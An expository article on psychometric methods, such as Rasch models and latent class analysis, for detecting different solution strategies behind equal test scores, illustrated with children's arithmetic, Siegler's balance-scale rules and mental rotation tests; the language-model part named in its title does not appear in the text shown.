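# Different strategies behind equal test scores: how psychology detects them, and whether its methods work on language models

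## How can two people earn the same score in different ways?

A score on an ability test is usually the number of questions a person got right. People can get the same questions right by different methods, and since the 1980s psychologists have built statistical models to infer a person's method from their right and wrong answers. This work combines developmental psychology, where researchers watch children solve problems and ask how they did it, with psychometrics, the statistical study of tests.

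Three children can correctly answer 8 + 7 in different ways. One starts at 8 and counts seven more (counting on). Another splits the 7 into 2 and 5, adds the 2 to the 8 to make ten, and then adds the 5 (decomposition). A third remembers that the answer is 15 (retrieval). Each child scores one point, so the score doesn't show which method the child used. In the interview study *Children's Spontaneous Additive Strategy Relates to Multiplicative Reasoning*, 31 fourth graders all solved a word problem built on this sum, each by counting on, splitting a number to make ten, or working from a double such as 7 + 7.

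Longer tests allow more variety in method. Möhring, Moll and Szubielska (2024), in *Unpacking associations among children's spatial skills, mathematics, and arithmetic strategies*, gave 183 children aged six to eight 20 arithmetic problems and asked after each one how they had solved it. The average child got 13.7 right, and used decomposition 7.5 times, retrieval 3.8 times and counting on 3.6 times. For each of these methods, at least one child used it on all 20 problems and at least one never used it. Children who used decomposition more also tended to get more right, but nobody could tell from a child's total which methods the child had used.

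Hauenstein, Embretson and Kim (2024) point out in *Psychometric Modeling to Identify Examinees' Strategy Differences during Testing* that most scoring procedures rest on the assumption that equal scores come from the same processes. If the assumption is wrong, a score may predict other performance well for people who used one method and poorly for people who used another.

A strategy is a procedure that takes a test-taker from a question to an answer. Psychometricians call the question an item. A response pattern is the list of one person's answers, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. On a three-item test, 110 and 011 are different patterns with the same score of 2. A latent variable is a quantity that researchers have to infer because they can't observe it directly. Ability is a latent variable, and so is strategy when the only data are right and wrong answers.

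### When answers can reveal a strategy

In *Modeling Item Responses When Different Subjects Employ Different Solution Strategies*, Mislevy and Verhelst (1987) state that researchers can infer a strategy from response patterns only if some patterns are more likely under one strategy than under another. In practice, the strategy has to change which items are hard.

Two children can get the same sum right by counting in different ways. Counting from one takes 27 counts for 24 + 3 and 10 for 5 + 5, while counting up from the larger number takes three and five. In *Transitions in Strategy Choices*, Siegler (1988) gave four- and five-year-olds problems like 24 + 3, which are very hard to solve by counting from one but easy by counting up. Within two sessions, the share of counting trials on which the children counted up rose from 15% to 65%.

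Some six-year-olds add by showing both numbers on their fingers. *The Evolution of Finger Counting Strategies in Addition* reviews research by Dupont-Boime and Thevenot, who found that this works reasonably well for sums up to 10 and badly beyond that. A steep drop in accuracy just past 10 would be a hint that a child adds this way.

Other pairs of strategies are much harder to separate. Siegler reports that third and fourth graders' chance of solving a multiplication problem correctly by repeated addition correlates highly with their chance of retrieving the answer correctly from memory. He attributes this to children memorising the answers they work out, so they later misremember the answers to problems they often got wrong early on. The errors are also similar. A child who solves 8 × 4 by repeated addition may add one 4 too few or too many and get 28 or 36, and children who retrieve their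 answers make the same type of mistake. Children using either strategy will therefore tend to miss the same items. If both strategies gave the same probability of error on every item, right and wrong answers alone could not distinguish them, however many were collected.

A strategy also goes undetected if it makes every item harder by the same amount, because the person then looks like someone of lower ability. In the Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the person's ability minus the item's difficulty, so raising every item's difficulty by the same amount has the same effect as lowering the person's ability by that amount.

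### The Rasch model and its single order of difficulty

An item response model is a formula for the probability of a right answer, given a person's ability and the properties of the item. The simplest in wide use bears the name of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch:

P(correct) = exp(ability − difficulty) / (1 + exp(ability − difficulty))

Here exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. A person of ability 1 has a probability of 2.718 / 3.718, or 0.73, of getting an item of difficulty 0 right. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 0.5. Only the difference between the two enters the formula, so adding 1 to every difficulty has the same effect as subtracting 1 from the person's ability. A strategy that makes every item harder by the same amount therefore looks the same as lower ability.

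Psychometricians calculate the probability of a whole response pattern by assuming local independence, which means that for a person of a given ability, success on one item makes success on another neither more nor less likely. They can then multiply the probabilities of the individual responses. For example, a person of ability 1 has probabilities of 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50 of correctly answering three items of difficulty −1, 0 and 1. The pattern 110 therefore has a probability of 0.32, while 011 has a probability of only 0.04.

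Every item in the Rasch model has the same discrimination, meaning that the probability of success rises equally steeply with ability. The curves that plot success against ability therefore never cross, and an item that is harder than another for one person is harder for everyone. This is called an invariant item ordering, and *Investigating an invariant item ordering for polytomously scored items* (2010) offers methods for checking it on items with more than two score levels. Rost (1990) notes in *Rasch Models in Latent Classes* that a single set of difficulties for everyone is a strong requirement. It can fail because items are badly made or because people solve them in different ways.

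Unequal discrimination can also change which of two items is harder. Many item response models multiply the difference between ability and difficulty by a number specific to each item, called its discrimination. Suppose item A has difficulty 0 and discrimination 0.5, while item B has difficulty 0.5 and discrimination 2. A person of ability −1 has a 38% chance of answering A correctly and a 5% chance on B. For a person of ability 2, the chances are 73% and 95%. B is harder for the first person and A is harder for the second, even though both may be using the same strategy. So a change in the order of difficulty between weak and strong test-takers is poor evidence of two strategies by itself.

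### Same score, opposite patterns

Mislevy and Verhelst illustrate their condition with an invented three-item test. Each item asks whether two drawings could show the same object, rotated in the plane of the picture. A person can rotate the object mentally or compare its features one at a time. Rotation gets harder with larger angles and comparison gets harder with more features, so the test pairs large angles with few features.

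| Item | Angle | Features to match | Difficulty by rotation | Difficulty by comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60° | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| 2 | 120° | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 180° | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Under the Rasch model, how people who get exactly two items right divide among the three possible patterns depends only on the items' difficulties, not on the people's abilities. With the difficulties in the table, 67% of the rotators who score 2 miss item 3, and 9% miss item 1. Among people with the same score who compare features, 4% miss item 3 and 79% miss item 1.

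Mislevy and Verhelst then suppose that three quarters of all test-takers rotate, and that ability has the same bell-shaped distribution in both groups. The pattern 011 raises the probability that someone compared features from 0.25 to 0.72. That is a large shift for three answers, but it still leaves a 0.28 probability that the person rotated.

In ordinary Rasch scoring, the ability estimate depends only on the number of right answers. Someone who gets the first two of three items right (110) therefore receives the same estimate as someone who gets the last two right (011).

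Most real tests would also show much weaker contrasts than this one. According to Mislevy and Verhelst, test-makers design conventional tests to minimise differences between strategies, because these make the total score less reliable. Detecting strategies requires items that are hard with one strategy and easy with another, and an off-the-shelf test probably contains few of them.

### From pooled answers to latent classes

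Differences between strategies can cancel out when researchers pool everyone's answers. Rost simulated 1,800 people taking a 10-item test, with the items' order of difficulty reversed for half of the people. In the pooled data, every item had between 879 and 922 right answers, and a single Rasch model put all ten items within 0.07 of the same difficulty. An analyst would have concluded from these results that the items were about equally hard for everyone, even though each half of the test-takers found some items harder than others.

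When test-takers who use different strategies are pooled, the remaining evidence of those strategies is in how their answers to different items are related. In the three-item test, if half the test-takers rotate, half compare features, and all have ability 1, 69% get item 3 right overall. Among those who miss item 1, the 60° item, 83% get item 3 right, because they are more likely to have compared features, which makes item 3 easy. Local independence therefore fails in the pooled group, even though it holds within each strategy group.

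Latent class analysis exploits this failure. A latent class is a group whose membership nobody observes, and the analysis looks for classes within which the answers are independent again. (A mixture item response model does something similar but also lets people in the same class differ in ability.)

A test of fit doesn't always show that the data need more than one class of test-taker. Mislevy and Verhelst simulated 1,200 people answering four items, with 200 of them guessing at random, and fitted a plain Rasch model to all the data. Four items were too few to reveal the misfit, so the model comfortably passed the usual test (chi-square of 7.16 on 8 degrees of freedom) even though the guessers had pulled the estimated item difficulties closer together.

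Statisticians usually fit these models by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the observed answers most probable. For example, the pattern 110 on items of difficulty −1, 0 and 1 has a probability of 0.27 for a person of ability 0, 0.33 at ability 0.8 and 0.23 at ability 2. The probability peaks at about 0.8, so that is the ability estimate. With latent classes, statisticians can use the same method to estimate the class sizes and each class's item difficulties together, without knowing beforehand who belongs to which class.

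Likelihood can't settle how many classes there are, though, because a model with an extra class can always fit at least as well. When Rost took simulated data containing a single group and asked for three classes, he got three of respectable size, with 24%, 27% and 41% of the sample. They reflected random fluctuation. The usual remedy is an information criterion, a measure of fit with a charge for every parameter the model uses. The Akaike information criterion is

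AIC = −2 ln L + 2m

where L is the likelihood and m the number of parameters, and analysts prefer the model with the lowest value. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, replaces 2m with m ln N, where N is the number of test-takers.

The penalties in AIC and BIC can differ greatly. In Rost's model, one more class on a 10-item test adds 18 parameters. With 1,800 test-takers, ln L has to rise by more than 18 before the extra class improves AIC, and by more than about 67 before it improves BIC. Using BIC therefore tends to give fewer classes. AIC gave the right number in all three of Rost's simulated datasets, which contained one, two and three groups. But Rost had generated those data from the same kind of model he then fitted, and nobody knows that much about how real answers are produced.

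### Three kinds of variation

In the calculations so far, each person uses one strategy for the whole test. Mislevy and Verhelst explicitly make this assumption but call it "obviously undesirable" for many important problems. Strategies vary between people, and the same person's strategy varies between items and between repeated attempts at the same item.

*Cognitive Development Is a Reconstruction Process that May Follow Different Pathways* describes a study in which five-year-olds used at least eight strategies between them for small sums. The dominant strategy differed from child to child, but every child also used others, sometimes because of the size or order of the numbers, and sometimes when the same problem was repeated.

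Siegler's work suggests why a child's strategy depends on the item. Kindergarteners and first graders count up from the larger number more often on 9 + 1 than on 5 + 5. Counting up takes one count instead of ten on 9 + 1, but five instead of ten on 5 + 5. Young children find it harder to start counting from an arbitrary number than from one, so the smaller saving on 5 + 5 may not be worth the added difficulty. A child's strategy can also vary between attempts at the same item without such a reason. *The role of intraindividual variability in learning and cognitive development* gives the example of a first grader who counts out both numbers on her fingers and, a few minutes later, solves the identical problem by counting up from the larger one.

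On the three-item test, someone who picked the easier method for each item would face difficulties of −1, 0 and −1, so they would find the middle item hardest. Mislevy and Verhelst propose a separate class for such people. Someone of ability 1 who instead chose a method at random on every item would have success probabilities of 0.57, 0.68 and 0.69, and their chances on item 3 would be the same whether or not they missed item 1. Their answers would look like those of someone using a single strategy that made the three items similarly difficult. Most tests include each item only once, so to detect this kind of switching, researchers have to repeat items or collect process data, meaning evidence about how a person produced an answer, such as response times, eye movements or spoken reports.

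## How do children's answers to balance-scale problems reveal the rule they use?

In the 1970s Siegler built a test on which children who use different strategies get different items wrong. He adapted a task that the developmental psychologists Bärbel Inhelder and Jean Piaget had used to study how children reason about proportions. A child looks at a beam with evenly spaced pegs on each side of a pivot. Each side has some identical weights on one of its pegs, and the beam is held still. The child predicts whether the beam would tip left, tip right, or balance if it were free to move.

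The right answer depends on torque, the number of weights multiplied by their distance from the pivot. Three weights on the third peg have a torque of 9 and five weights on the first peg have a torque of 5, so the side with three weights goes down.

Siegler proposed that children use one of four rules, which Hofman, Visser and colleagues (2015) set out in *The Balance-Scale Task Revisited*. A child using Rule I compares the number of weights on each side and ignores distance. With Rule II, the child looks at distance too, but only if the weights are equal. A child using Rule III always considers both but doesn't know how to combine them, so guesses when one side has more weight and the other more distance. Rule IV is to compare the torques. Children under eight usually start with Rule I, according to *The Effect of Feedback and Operational Experience on Children's Rule Learning* (2017), and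 only a minority of adolescents and adults ever use Rule IV.

Siegler used six types of problem to distinguish these rules. In the table, "3 at 2" means three weights on the second peg, and the percentages are the success rates expected from children using each rule.

| Item type | Example (left, right) | Rule I | Rule II | Rule III | Rule IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | 3 at 2, 3 at 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
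| Weight | 5 at 4, 3 at 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Distance | 5 at 1, 5 at 3 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Conflict-weight | 1 at 5, 2 at 3 | 100 | 100 | 33 | 100 |
| Conflict-distance | 3 at 3, 5 at 1 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 100 |
| Conflict-balance | 2 at 3, 3 at 2 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 100 |
| Expected score on 24 items, four of each type | | 12 | 16 | 16 | 24 |

Rules II and III have the same expected score. Both give 12 right answers on the balance, weight and distance items. On the 12 conflict items, a child using Rule II gets all four conflict-weight items right and the other eight wrong. A child using Rule III guesses among three answers on the conflict items and also gets four right on average, but spread over the three types.

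Guessers' scores vary, and only about 24% of guessers would score exactly 16. The chance that a guesser would get the four conflict-weight items right and the other eight conflict items wrong, as Rule II predicts, is about 1 in 2,000. If the researcher also records which wrong answer the child gave, the chance of matching Rule II on all 12 conflict items falls to about 1 in 530,000.

### Getting worse by learning more

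On conflict-weight items, the heavier side goes down, so a child who ignores distance answers correctly despite using the wrong rule. Once the child understands that distance always matters, but can't yet combine it with the number of weights, accuracy should fall from 100% to 33%. It should recover only when the child learns to compare torques.

This pattern is incompatible with the Rasch model, in which a more able person always has a better chance on every item. It also complicates ordinary scoring. *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition* (Schapiro and McClelland, 2009) describes an experiment by the psychologists Brenda Jansen and Han van der Maas in which scores on conflict-weight items correlated negatively with scores on the other types. Jansen and van der Maas left the conflict-weight items out of their total scores, which removed the items that best separate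 Rule II from Rule III.

### Matching children to rules

In Siegler's own method, rule assessment, the researcher lists the answers each rule would produce and assigns each child to the rule that best fits the child's answers, as long as there aren't too many mismatches. The method doesn't rely on children's explanations.

Jansen and van der Maas (1997), in *Statistical Test of the Rule Assessment Methodology by Latent Class Analysis*, object that the number of matching answers required to assign a child to a rule is arbitrary. Suppose that children using Rule II slip at random on one item in ten. If the researcher requires 20 matching answers out of 24, 91% of these children will count as Rule II users, but if the researcher requires 22, only 56% will. Rule assessment does not estimate how often children slip, so it gives no statistical grounds for preferring one cut-off to the other.

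A researcher can also identify only the rules on the list. Later studies proposed that some children add the number of weights to the distance on each side and compare the sums. An item with three weights on the third peg on one side and five on the first peg on the other can distinguish this rule from Rules I, II and IV. Both sums are 6, so a child who adds will answer "balance". A child using Rule I or II will say that the side with five weights goes down, and a child using Rule IV will say that the side with three does.

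Other conflict items don't distinguish the addition rule from Rule IV. With two weights on the third peg against three on the second, both the torques and the sums are equal, so a child who adds gets the right answer. If every conflict item on a test were like this, rule assessment would classify children who add as users of Rule IV. Hofman and colleagues therefore divide each type of conflict item into those that addition solves and those that it doesn't. On a 24-item test with 12 non-conflict items and six conflict items of each kind, a child who always added would score 18, and a researcher who hadn't considered addition might classify the child as a Rule III user who made some lucky guesses.

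### Letting the data suggest the rules

Latent class analysis addresses both problems. The researcher doesn't specify the rules in advance but estimates how many groups of children the data support and how each group tends to answer. For a child's full set of answers r, the model is

P(r) = Σ_c P(c) × Π_i P(r_i | c)

Here P(c) is the share of children in class c, and P(r_i | c) is the probability that a child in that class gives answer r_i to item i. Π multiplies the probabilities for the items, as local independence allows, and Σ adds the results over the classes. In this model, unlike in a Rasch model, children in the same class have the same probability of success on a given item.

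The formula also gives the probability that a particular child belongs to each class. Jansen and van der Maas gave 314 children aged six to ten a short test as part of the experiment mentioned above, and estimated these success rates from their answers. (They called a class with poor results on every item type Rule 0.)

| Class | Share of children | Distance (three items) | Weight | Conflict-weight | Conflict-distance |
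|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule I | 0.37 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Rule II | 0.32 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Rule III | 0.21 | 0.95 to 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Rule 0 | 0.09 | 0.06 to 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.22 |

The predicted fall on conflict-weight items is there, from 0.94 under Rule II to 0.42 under Rule III.

Two children can each get five of the six items right but miss different items. If a child misses only the conflict-distance item, the Rule II class share times the probability of that pattern is 0.32 × 0.84³ × 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.94, or 0.159. The same product is 0.040 for Rule III and close to zero for the other two classes, so the child has about an 80% probability of being in the Rule II class. For a child who misses only the conflict-weight item, the same calculation gives a 99% probability of Rule III.

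In *Towards better computational models of the balance scale task* (2007), Van der Maas, Quinlan and Jansen describe rule assessment as similar to a very restricted latent class analysis. The researcher fixes the rules and the answers each rule gives beforehand, and estimates nothing.

### What the classes looked like

Jansen and van der Maas (1997) analysed the answers of 484 pupils in Grades 7 and 8. They found groups of pupils whose answers fit a rule, but some of these rules weren't Siegler's. No group had acquired the correct rule, and the rules between the early ones and the correct one were hard to identify.

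Their much larger follow-up study, *The Development of Children's Rule Use on the Balance Scale Task* (2002), gave 805 children aged 5 to 19 a paper test with five items of each of five types: weight, distance, conflict-weight, and the versions of conflict-distance and conflict-balance that can be solved by addition. Adding weight and distance gives the wrong answer on the conflict-weight items, so children who added would answer them differently from children who compared torques.

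Rules I, II and IV and the addition rule each appeared as a class. Children in another class predicted that the side with the weights nearer the pivot would go down, a rule that probably nobody would have listed in advance. On distance items, these children and Rule I users are both wrong, but only Rule I users answer "balance". Right-or-wrong scoring would have merged the two groups on those items.

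Two other classes were harder to interpret. Jansen and van der Maas read them as Rule III, or as something between Rule III and addition. Hofman and colleagues reanalysed the data from 779 of these children with a somewhat different model and found nine classes, three of them unclear. Children in the Rule I class had an average probability of 0.95 of belonging there, compared with 0.56 to 0.63 in the three unclear classes. The evidence that Rule III is a single way of answering is therefore much weaker than the evidence for Rule I. That may be unsurprising, since "muddling through" could cover several methods.

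Two other studies give some support for the classes. Liu (2013), in *Latent Class Analysis of 6 to 15-Year-Old Chinese Children's Rule Use*, fitted the same kind of model to the answers of 457 children and found that six classes described them well. Jansen, Raijmakers and Visser (2006), in *Learning on the Balance Scale Task*, found that children in the Rule I and Rule II classes responded differently to training items and feedback. The second result is a more useful check on the rules because it doesn't rely only on the answers used to form the classes.

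All these analyses put each child in one class for the whole test. But the 2002 study found both consistent and inconsistent rule use, and its proposed model of development allows for both gradual and sudden transitions. Rijkes and Kelderman (2007), in *Latent-response Rasch models for strategy shifts in problem-solving processes*, extended the Rasch model to include strategy shifts. They used it to test several hypotheses from Siegler's theory about these shifts in 484 Dutch children aged 12 and 13. These were probably the same pupils as in the 1997 analysis, judging by their number and ages.

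### Rules without rules

Children whose answers fit Rule I may not be following any rule. In 1989, James McClelland used a connectionist model to show how this could happen. Such a model is a network of simple units that learns by gradually adjusting the strength of the connections between them.

McClelland's network took the weights and distances on each side as input, processed weight and distance separately, and then combined them to produce an answer. He trained it on all 625 combinations of one to five weights placed one to five pegs from the center on each side, with nine extra copies of every item on which the two distances were equal. The extra copies taught it to rely mainly on weight. He put no rules into the network, yet its answers resembled Rule I early in training and Rule II later.

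In 1997, Jansen and van der Maas applied latent class analysis to the network's answers. The latent class models didn't fit, and they concluded that rules couldn't describe the network's behaviour. In *Re-thinking stages of cognitive development* (2007), Quinlan, van der Maas and colleagues tried a different type of network, which adds units as it learns. These networks showed some of the rules that children use, but they never mastered torque and also showed rules that no one had seen in children.

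Shultz and Takane (2007), in *Rule following and rule use in the balance-scale task*, replied that the unfamiliar rules might be artifacts of the statistical method. They argued that latent class analysis tends to produce small, unreliable classes that are hard to interpret, in both simulated data and studies of people. Van der Maas and colleagues responded with new simulations in which the method reliably detected small classes.

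Both sides could be partly right. Hofman and colleagues cite a later simulation with classes of only 20 members. The analysis found the right number of classes and put people in the right ones, but it estimated their response probabilities very imprecisely. That would be enough to show that a small group exists, but not to say confidently which rule it follows. These simulations also start from data that contain real classes. If children actually differ by degree, a latent class model can still divide them into spurious classes.

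### Do children jump from Rule I to Rule II?

Schapiro and McClelland looked for signs of gradual change in Jansen and van der Maas's data on the 314 children. They focused on the move from Rule I to Rule II because supporters of the rule account considered it some of their best evidence.

Without the conflict-weight item, the short test had five items, on which a child using Rule I should score 1 and a child using Rule II should score 4. The children took one version of the test before a series of distance problems and another version afterwards. The first time, 52% scored 1, 24% scored 4, and only 13% scored 2 or 3. Two separate peaks like these are expected if children use distinct rules, but no child strictly following Rule I or Rule II would score 2 or 3.

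Of the children who improved from a score of 1, 57% scored 2 or 3 on the second test, which suggests partial sensitivity to distance. But another 37% went straight to 4, as they would if they had switched rules.

The distance problems in between gave another way to look for a jump. Both sides had the same number of weights, and the difference in distance rose from one peg to five and then fell back to one. About a third of the children ignored distance throughout, and another third got everything right. Among the rest, 26 began to answer correctly as the difference grew and stayed correct. Half of these switched when the difference was only two pegs, so a small increase in attention to distance could explain the change. Another 11 used distance only when the difference was large enough, and went back to answering "balance" at the same point on the way down.

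Seven children showed hysteresis: they kept using distance even after the difference in distance had shrunk below the size that first prompted them to use it. Jansen and van der Maas had treated this as evidence of a real discontinuity.

McClelland's original network never showed hysteresis or a lasting switch, because nothing in it could change during a test. Schapiro and McClelland added random noise and let the network adjust its attention to weight and distance after each answer, in the direction that would have made that answer more clear-cut. The new version showed hysteresis in 2.0% of test sessions and a lasting switch in 5.2%, compared with 2.2% and 8.3% of the children. So hysteresis can't prove that a child has switched between discrete rules.

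Some children changed more abruptly than the network did, though. When the network improved from a score of 1, it went straight to 4 only 11% of the time, compared with 37% for the children. Schapiro and McClelland had also tried several other extensions before choosing this one. Their result shows that a system without rules can produce most of these patterns, but they allow that explicit rules may play a part, particularly in Rule IV, where a person may deliberately multiply.

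Schapiro and McClelland also objected to latent class analysis itself, because its results depend on the researcher's choices. Jansen and van der Maas had used three classes for the first test and four for the second, and the share of children in the Rule II class appeared to fall from 39% to 32%. When Schapiro and McClelland applied the same classes to both tests, the share rose instead, from 39% to 50% with the first test's classes and from 24% to 32% with the second's.

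### Comparing the two accounts directly

If children follow rules, those who use the same rule should find all items of the same type equally hard. If they instead judge how much the two sides differ, an item should get easier as the difference in torque grows. Hofman and colleagues used this contrast to compare two latent class models. The rule-based model gives each class of children a single set of response probabilities for each item type, while the hybrid model also lets those probabilities change with the size of the torque difference.

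They fitted both models to data from the 779 children who had taken the paper test and from 566 children who had played a balance-scale game on Math Garden, a Dutch practice website. For the paper test, the rule-based model with nine classes had the better BIC (12,152 against 12,315). For the online game, the hybrid model with four classes had the better BIC (9,461 against 9,510), and none of its classes clearly matched Rule I, Rule II or Rule IV.

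The paper-test result depends on the choice of criterion. The hybrid model had 64 more parameters, which add about 426 points to its BIC with 779 children. Its BIC was only 163 points higher than the other model's, so the hybrid must have lowered −2 ln L by about 263. AIC adds only 128 points for the same parameters, so it would have favoured the hybrid. The size of the difference therefore probably had some effect even on paper, and Hofman and colleagues did find one on the conflict-distance items.

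They also wrote a model with no classes at all. Each child has a number α between 0 and 1 for how much weight counts relative to distance:

θ = α × (difference in weights) + (1 − α) × (difference in distances)

The child predicts that the beam will tip right if θ is far enough above zero and left if it is far enough below zero, and otherwise answers "balance". On the item with three weights on the third peg on the left and five on the first peg on the right, the weight difference is 2 and the distance difference is −2, counting right minus left. With α = 1, θ is 2 and the child says right, as under Rule I. With α = 0.5, θ is 0 and the child says "balance", as under the addition rule. With α = 0.2, θ is −1.2 and the child says left, which is correct, unless they strongly prefer to say "balance". Changing α alone can therefore produce the answers of three different rules on a single item.

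If children differed only by degree, the distribution of their α values should have a single peak. It didn't on the paper test, where 277 children (36%) were at exactly 1, meaning that they ignored distance on the conflict items, and most of the others were around 0.5. Online, only 4.2% were at 1, and the large majority were around 0.5. Hofman and colleagues judged that even this model needs a rule-based component. But they estimated the model separately for each child and didn't formally compare its fit with the latent class models', so a purely continuous account has not been directly tested against the rules statistically.

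It isn't clear why the online children answered so differently. They had 20 seconds per item, saw at once whether they were right, and won or lost rewards that depended on speed. They were also younger on average, and most had already played the game, often for hundreds of items. On the paper test, the class a child's answers fell into was related to age, while online it was related to practice and not to age. Hofman and colleagues suspect that the time pressure, feedback and rewards led children to use a different process, but their study wasn't designed to separate these influences.

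## Does everyone rotate the figures in a mental rotation test?

Mental rotation means imagining an object turned to a new orientation. Shepard and Metzler (1971), in *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, measured how long it takes. They showed eight adults 1,600 pairs of line drawings. Each drawing showed an object made of ten cubes, joined into an arm with three right-angled bends. In half the pairs, both drawings showed the same object, at orientations up to 180° apart. In the other half, one object was a mirror image of the other, so no rotation could make them match. The participants pulled one lever for "same" and another for "different".

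People took about one second to recognize that two objects matched when they had the same orientation, and four to six seconds, depending on the person, when they were 180° apart. The time rose in a straight line with the angle for every participant, whether the object had turned in the plane of the picture or in depth. The extra three to five seconds over 180° correspond to speeds of 60° to 36° per second, and Shepard and Metzler put the average at roughly 60°. All eight participants said that they imagined turning one object until it lined up with the other, and that they couldn't do this faster than a certain speed.

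On the balance scale, researchers could identify children's rules from their mistakes. Shepard and Metzler's participants got only 3.2% of the pairs wrong, so their answers contained almost no information about strategy, and the evidence for rotation came from response times.

The experiment also made other strategies difficult. Shepard and Metzler used mirror images for the "different" pairs so that nobody could answer by spotting a feature that only one object had. Their result is good evidence that people rotate when they have no easy alternative, but a test whose wrong answers aren't mirror images may offer one.

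### Three ways to compare two objects

*Ability and sex differences in spatial thinking* (Hegarty, 2017) distinguishes two forms of rotation. In holistic rotation, a person turns a mental image of the whole object. In piecemeal rotation, the person turns one part until it lines up with the matching part of the other object, then applies the same rotation to the remaining parts to see if they match. People can also use analytic strategies, in which they compare features that don't depend on orientation, such as the number of cubes in each arm.

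If people used only one of these strategies, their times and errors should differ roughly as follows.

| Strategy | Response time | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic rotation | Rises with the angle, whatever the number of parts | More common at large angles |
| Piecemeal rotation | Rises with the angle, more steeply for objects with more parts | More common at large angles and with more parts |
| Analytic comparison | Rises with the number of features to check, not with the angle | Common for mirror images at any angle |

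The prediction about errors under rotation has some support. Mislevy and Verhelst cite evidence that the log-odds of a right answer change roughly linearly with the angle of rotation. In a Rasch model, this means each extra degree makes an item harder by about the same amount.

Researchers can't always tell from response times at different angles whether a person rotates the whole object or one part at a time. Someone who turns three parts one after another by 120°, at 60° per second, takes two seconds per part, or six seconds in total. Someone who turns the whole object at 20° per second also takes six seconds. To tell these two people apart, a researcher has to vary the number of parts as well as the angle.

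The evidence is mixed on whether people rotate a figure as a whole or piece by piece. *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments* (Khazoum, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment in which people compared rotated flat shapes equally fast however complex the shapes were, as holistic rotation predicts. It also reviews eye-tracking work suggesting that people take in the cube figures one part after another. Shepard and Metzler's participants said they recognised a mirror image by lining up one end of the two objects and finding that the other ends didn't match, which sounds more like piecemeal rotation.

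### What a straight line can hide

A person's average response time can rise in a straight line with the angle even if they don't rotate the figure on every trial. Suppose someone rotates at 60° per second on half of the trials and answers the rest in 1.5 seconds regardless of the angle. Their average time will still rise in a straight line, as if they always rotated at 120° per second. To detect the mixture, a researcher has to look at how widely the times vary at each angle.

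Khazoum and colleagues studied 15 people who compared cube figures in virtual reality, after excluding another four for atypical behaviour. Average response times rose with the angle between the figures, as usual, but individual times varied widely at every angle. Some answers at large angles came too quickly to fit rotation at a fixed speed.

In a second version of the task, participants could turn one of the objects with a thumbstick, but it disappeared from view while turning. They averaged only 1.05 turns per trial, each about 73°, and typically answered with the objects still up to 45° out of alignment. Khazoum and colleagues infer that people can mentally jump to a new orientation without passing through the angles in between.

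The thumbstick may have encouraged these jumps. Accuracy and average times were similar in the two versions, which suggests that people did much the same thing in both, but with the thumbstick they took about as long at 180° as at 120°. *Data-Driven Analysis of Physical and Mental Rotation Strategies* also let people turn the figures. It grouped 2,999 attempts by 50 secondary school students according to how the angle between the figures changed, found several distinct patterns of movement, and interpreted each as a strategy.

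Eye movements could show whether people change strategy with the angle even when they can't touch the objects. The conference abstract *Cognitive Strategies in the Mental Rotation Task Revealed by Eye Tracking* (2025) describes an experiment that tests this by comparing trials with small and large angles.

### A test that some people can pass without rotating

Psychologists usually measure spatial ability with a different task, the Mental Rotations Test, which Steven Vandenberg and Allan Kuse published in 1978. Each item has a target figure and four options, two of which show the target from another angle. The test-taker has to mark both to get the point, and normally has three minutes for ten items.

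On some items, the wrong options are mirror images of the target, as in Shepard and Metzler's experiment. On others, they have a different structure. In an example from Hegarty, the two end arms of the target are parallel, while those of the wrong options are perpendicular. A test-taker who notices this can solve the item without rotating anything.

Geiser, Lehmann and Eid (*Separating “Rotators” From “Nonrotators” in the Mental Rotations Test*, 2006) applied latent class analysis to the answers of 1,695 German pupils and students on 24 items. They found five classes. Three differed mainly in how many items people reached before time ran out, and a fourth did very poorly. People in the fifth had low scores overall but did well on items whose wrong options had a different structure from the target figure. Geiser and colleagues concluded that these people used an analytic strategy, and called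 them nonrotators.

The three classes that differed in how many items people reached are probably not three strategies. Latent class analysis assumes that everyone in a class works at the same speed, so it has to add classes when people work at different speeds, even if everyone rotates the figures.

The nonrotators stood out because the test contained both types of item. There are six ways to choose two options out of four, so someone who guesses has a one in six chance of getting an item right. On a test with ten items of each type, a person who always notices differences in structure but can't tell mirror images apart will get all ten structure items and, on average, 1.7 of the mirror items right, for a total of 11.7. Someone with a 58% chance on every item will average about the same total. The nonrotator would look like someone who was guessing on a test with only mirror items, and like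 an excellent rotator on a test with only structure items.

Geiser and colleagues inferred the class's strategy from which items its members got right, but poor rotation could produce the same pattern. Someone who rotates badly might picture the turned object clearly enough to reject a figure with a different structure, but not clearly enough to reject a mirror image.

### Asking people what they did

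Hegarty asked 47 undergraduates to think aloud while they solved ten items of the test without a time limit. Rotation was by far the most common strategy. The students showed signs of it on 76% of trials, and 43 of them reported using it afterwards. But the students used an average of 1.87 strategies per trial, so most weren't relying on rotation alone.

Thirteen students reported comparing the global shape of the figures, for example by checking whether the end arms were parallel. They tended to score higher on the test (a correlation of 0.37). Some of the most successful students used this strategy to rule out options, which left them fewer to rotate.

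This seems to conflict with the German study, where the people who seemed to use an analytic strategy did poorly overall. A likely explanation is that the nonrotator class contained only people who relied entirely on features. Someone who used features to rule out some options and rotated the rest would do well on both types of item, and the analysis would group them with other good performers. If so, the size of the nonrotator class is a poor measure of how many people used any analytic strategy.

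The term "analytic" also covers several methods. Women were overrepresented among Geiser and colleagues' nonrotators, but in Hegarty's study men reported the global-shape strategy more often. Women more often described the direction of each bend in the figure, such as three cubes down and then four to the left. Students who did this more while thinking aloud tended to get fewer of the think-aloud items right (a correlation of −0.32). With only 47 students, this correlation is imprecise, and thinking aloud may have changed how they worked.

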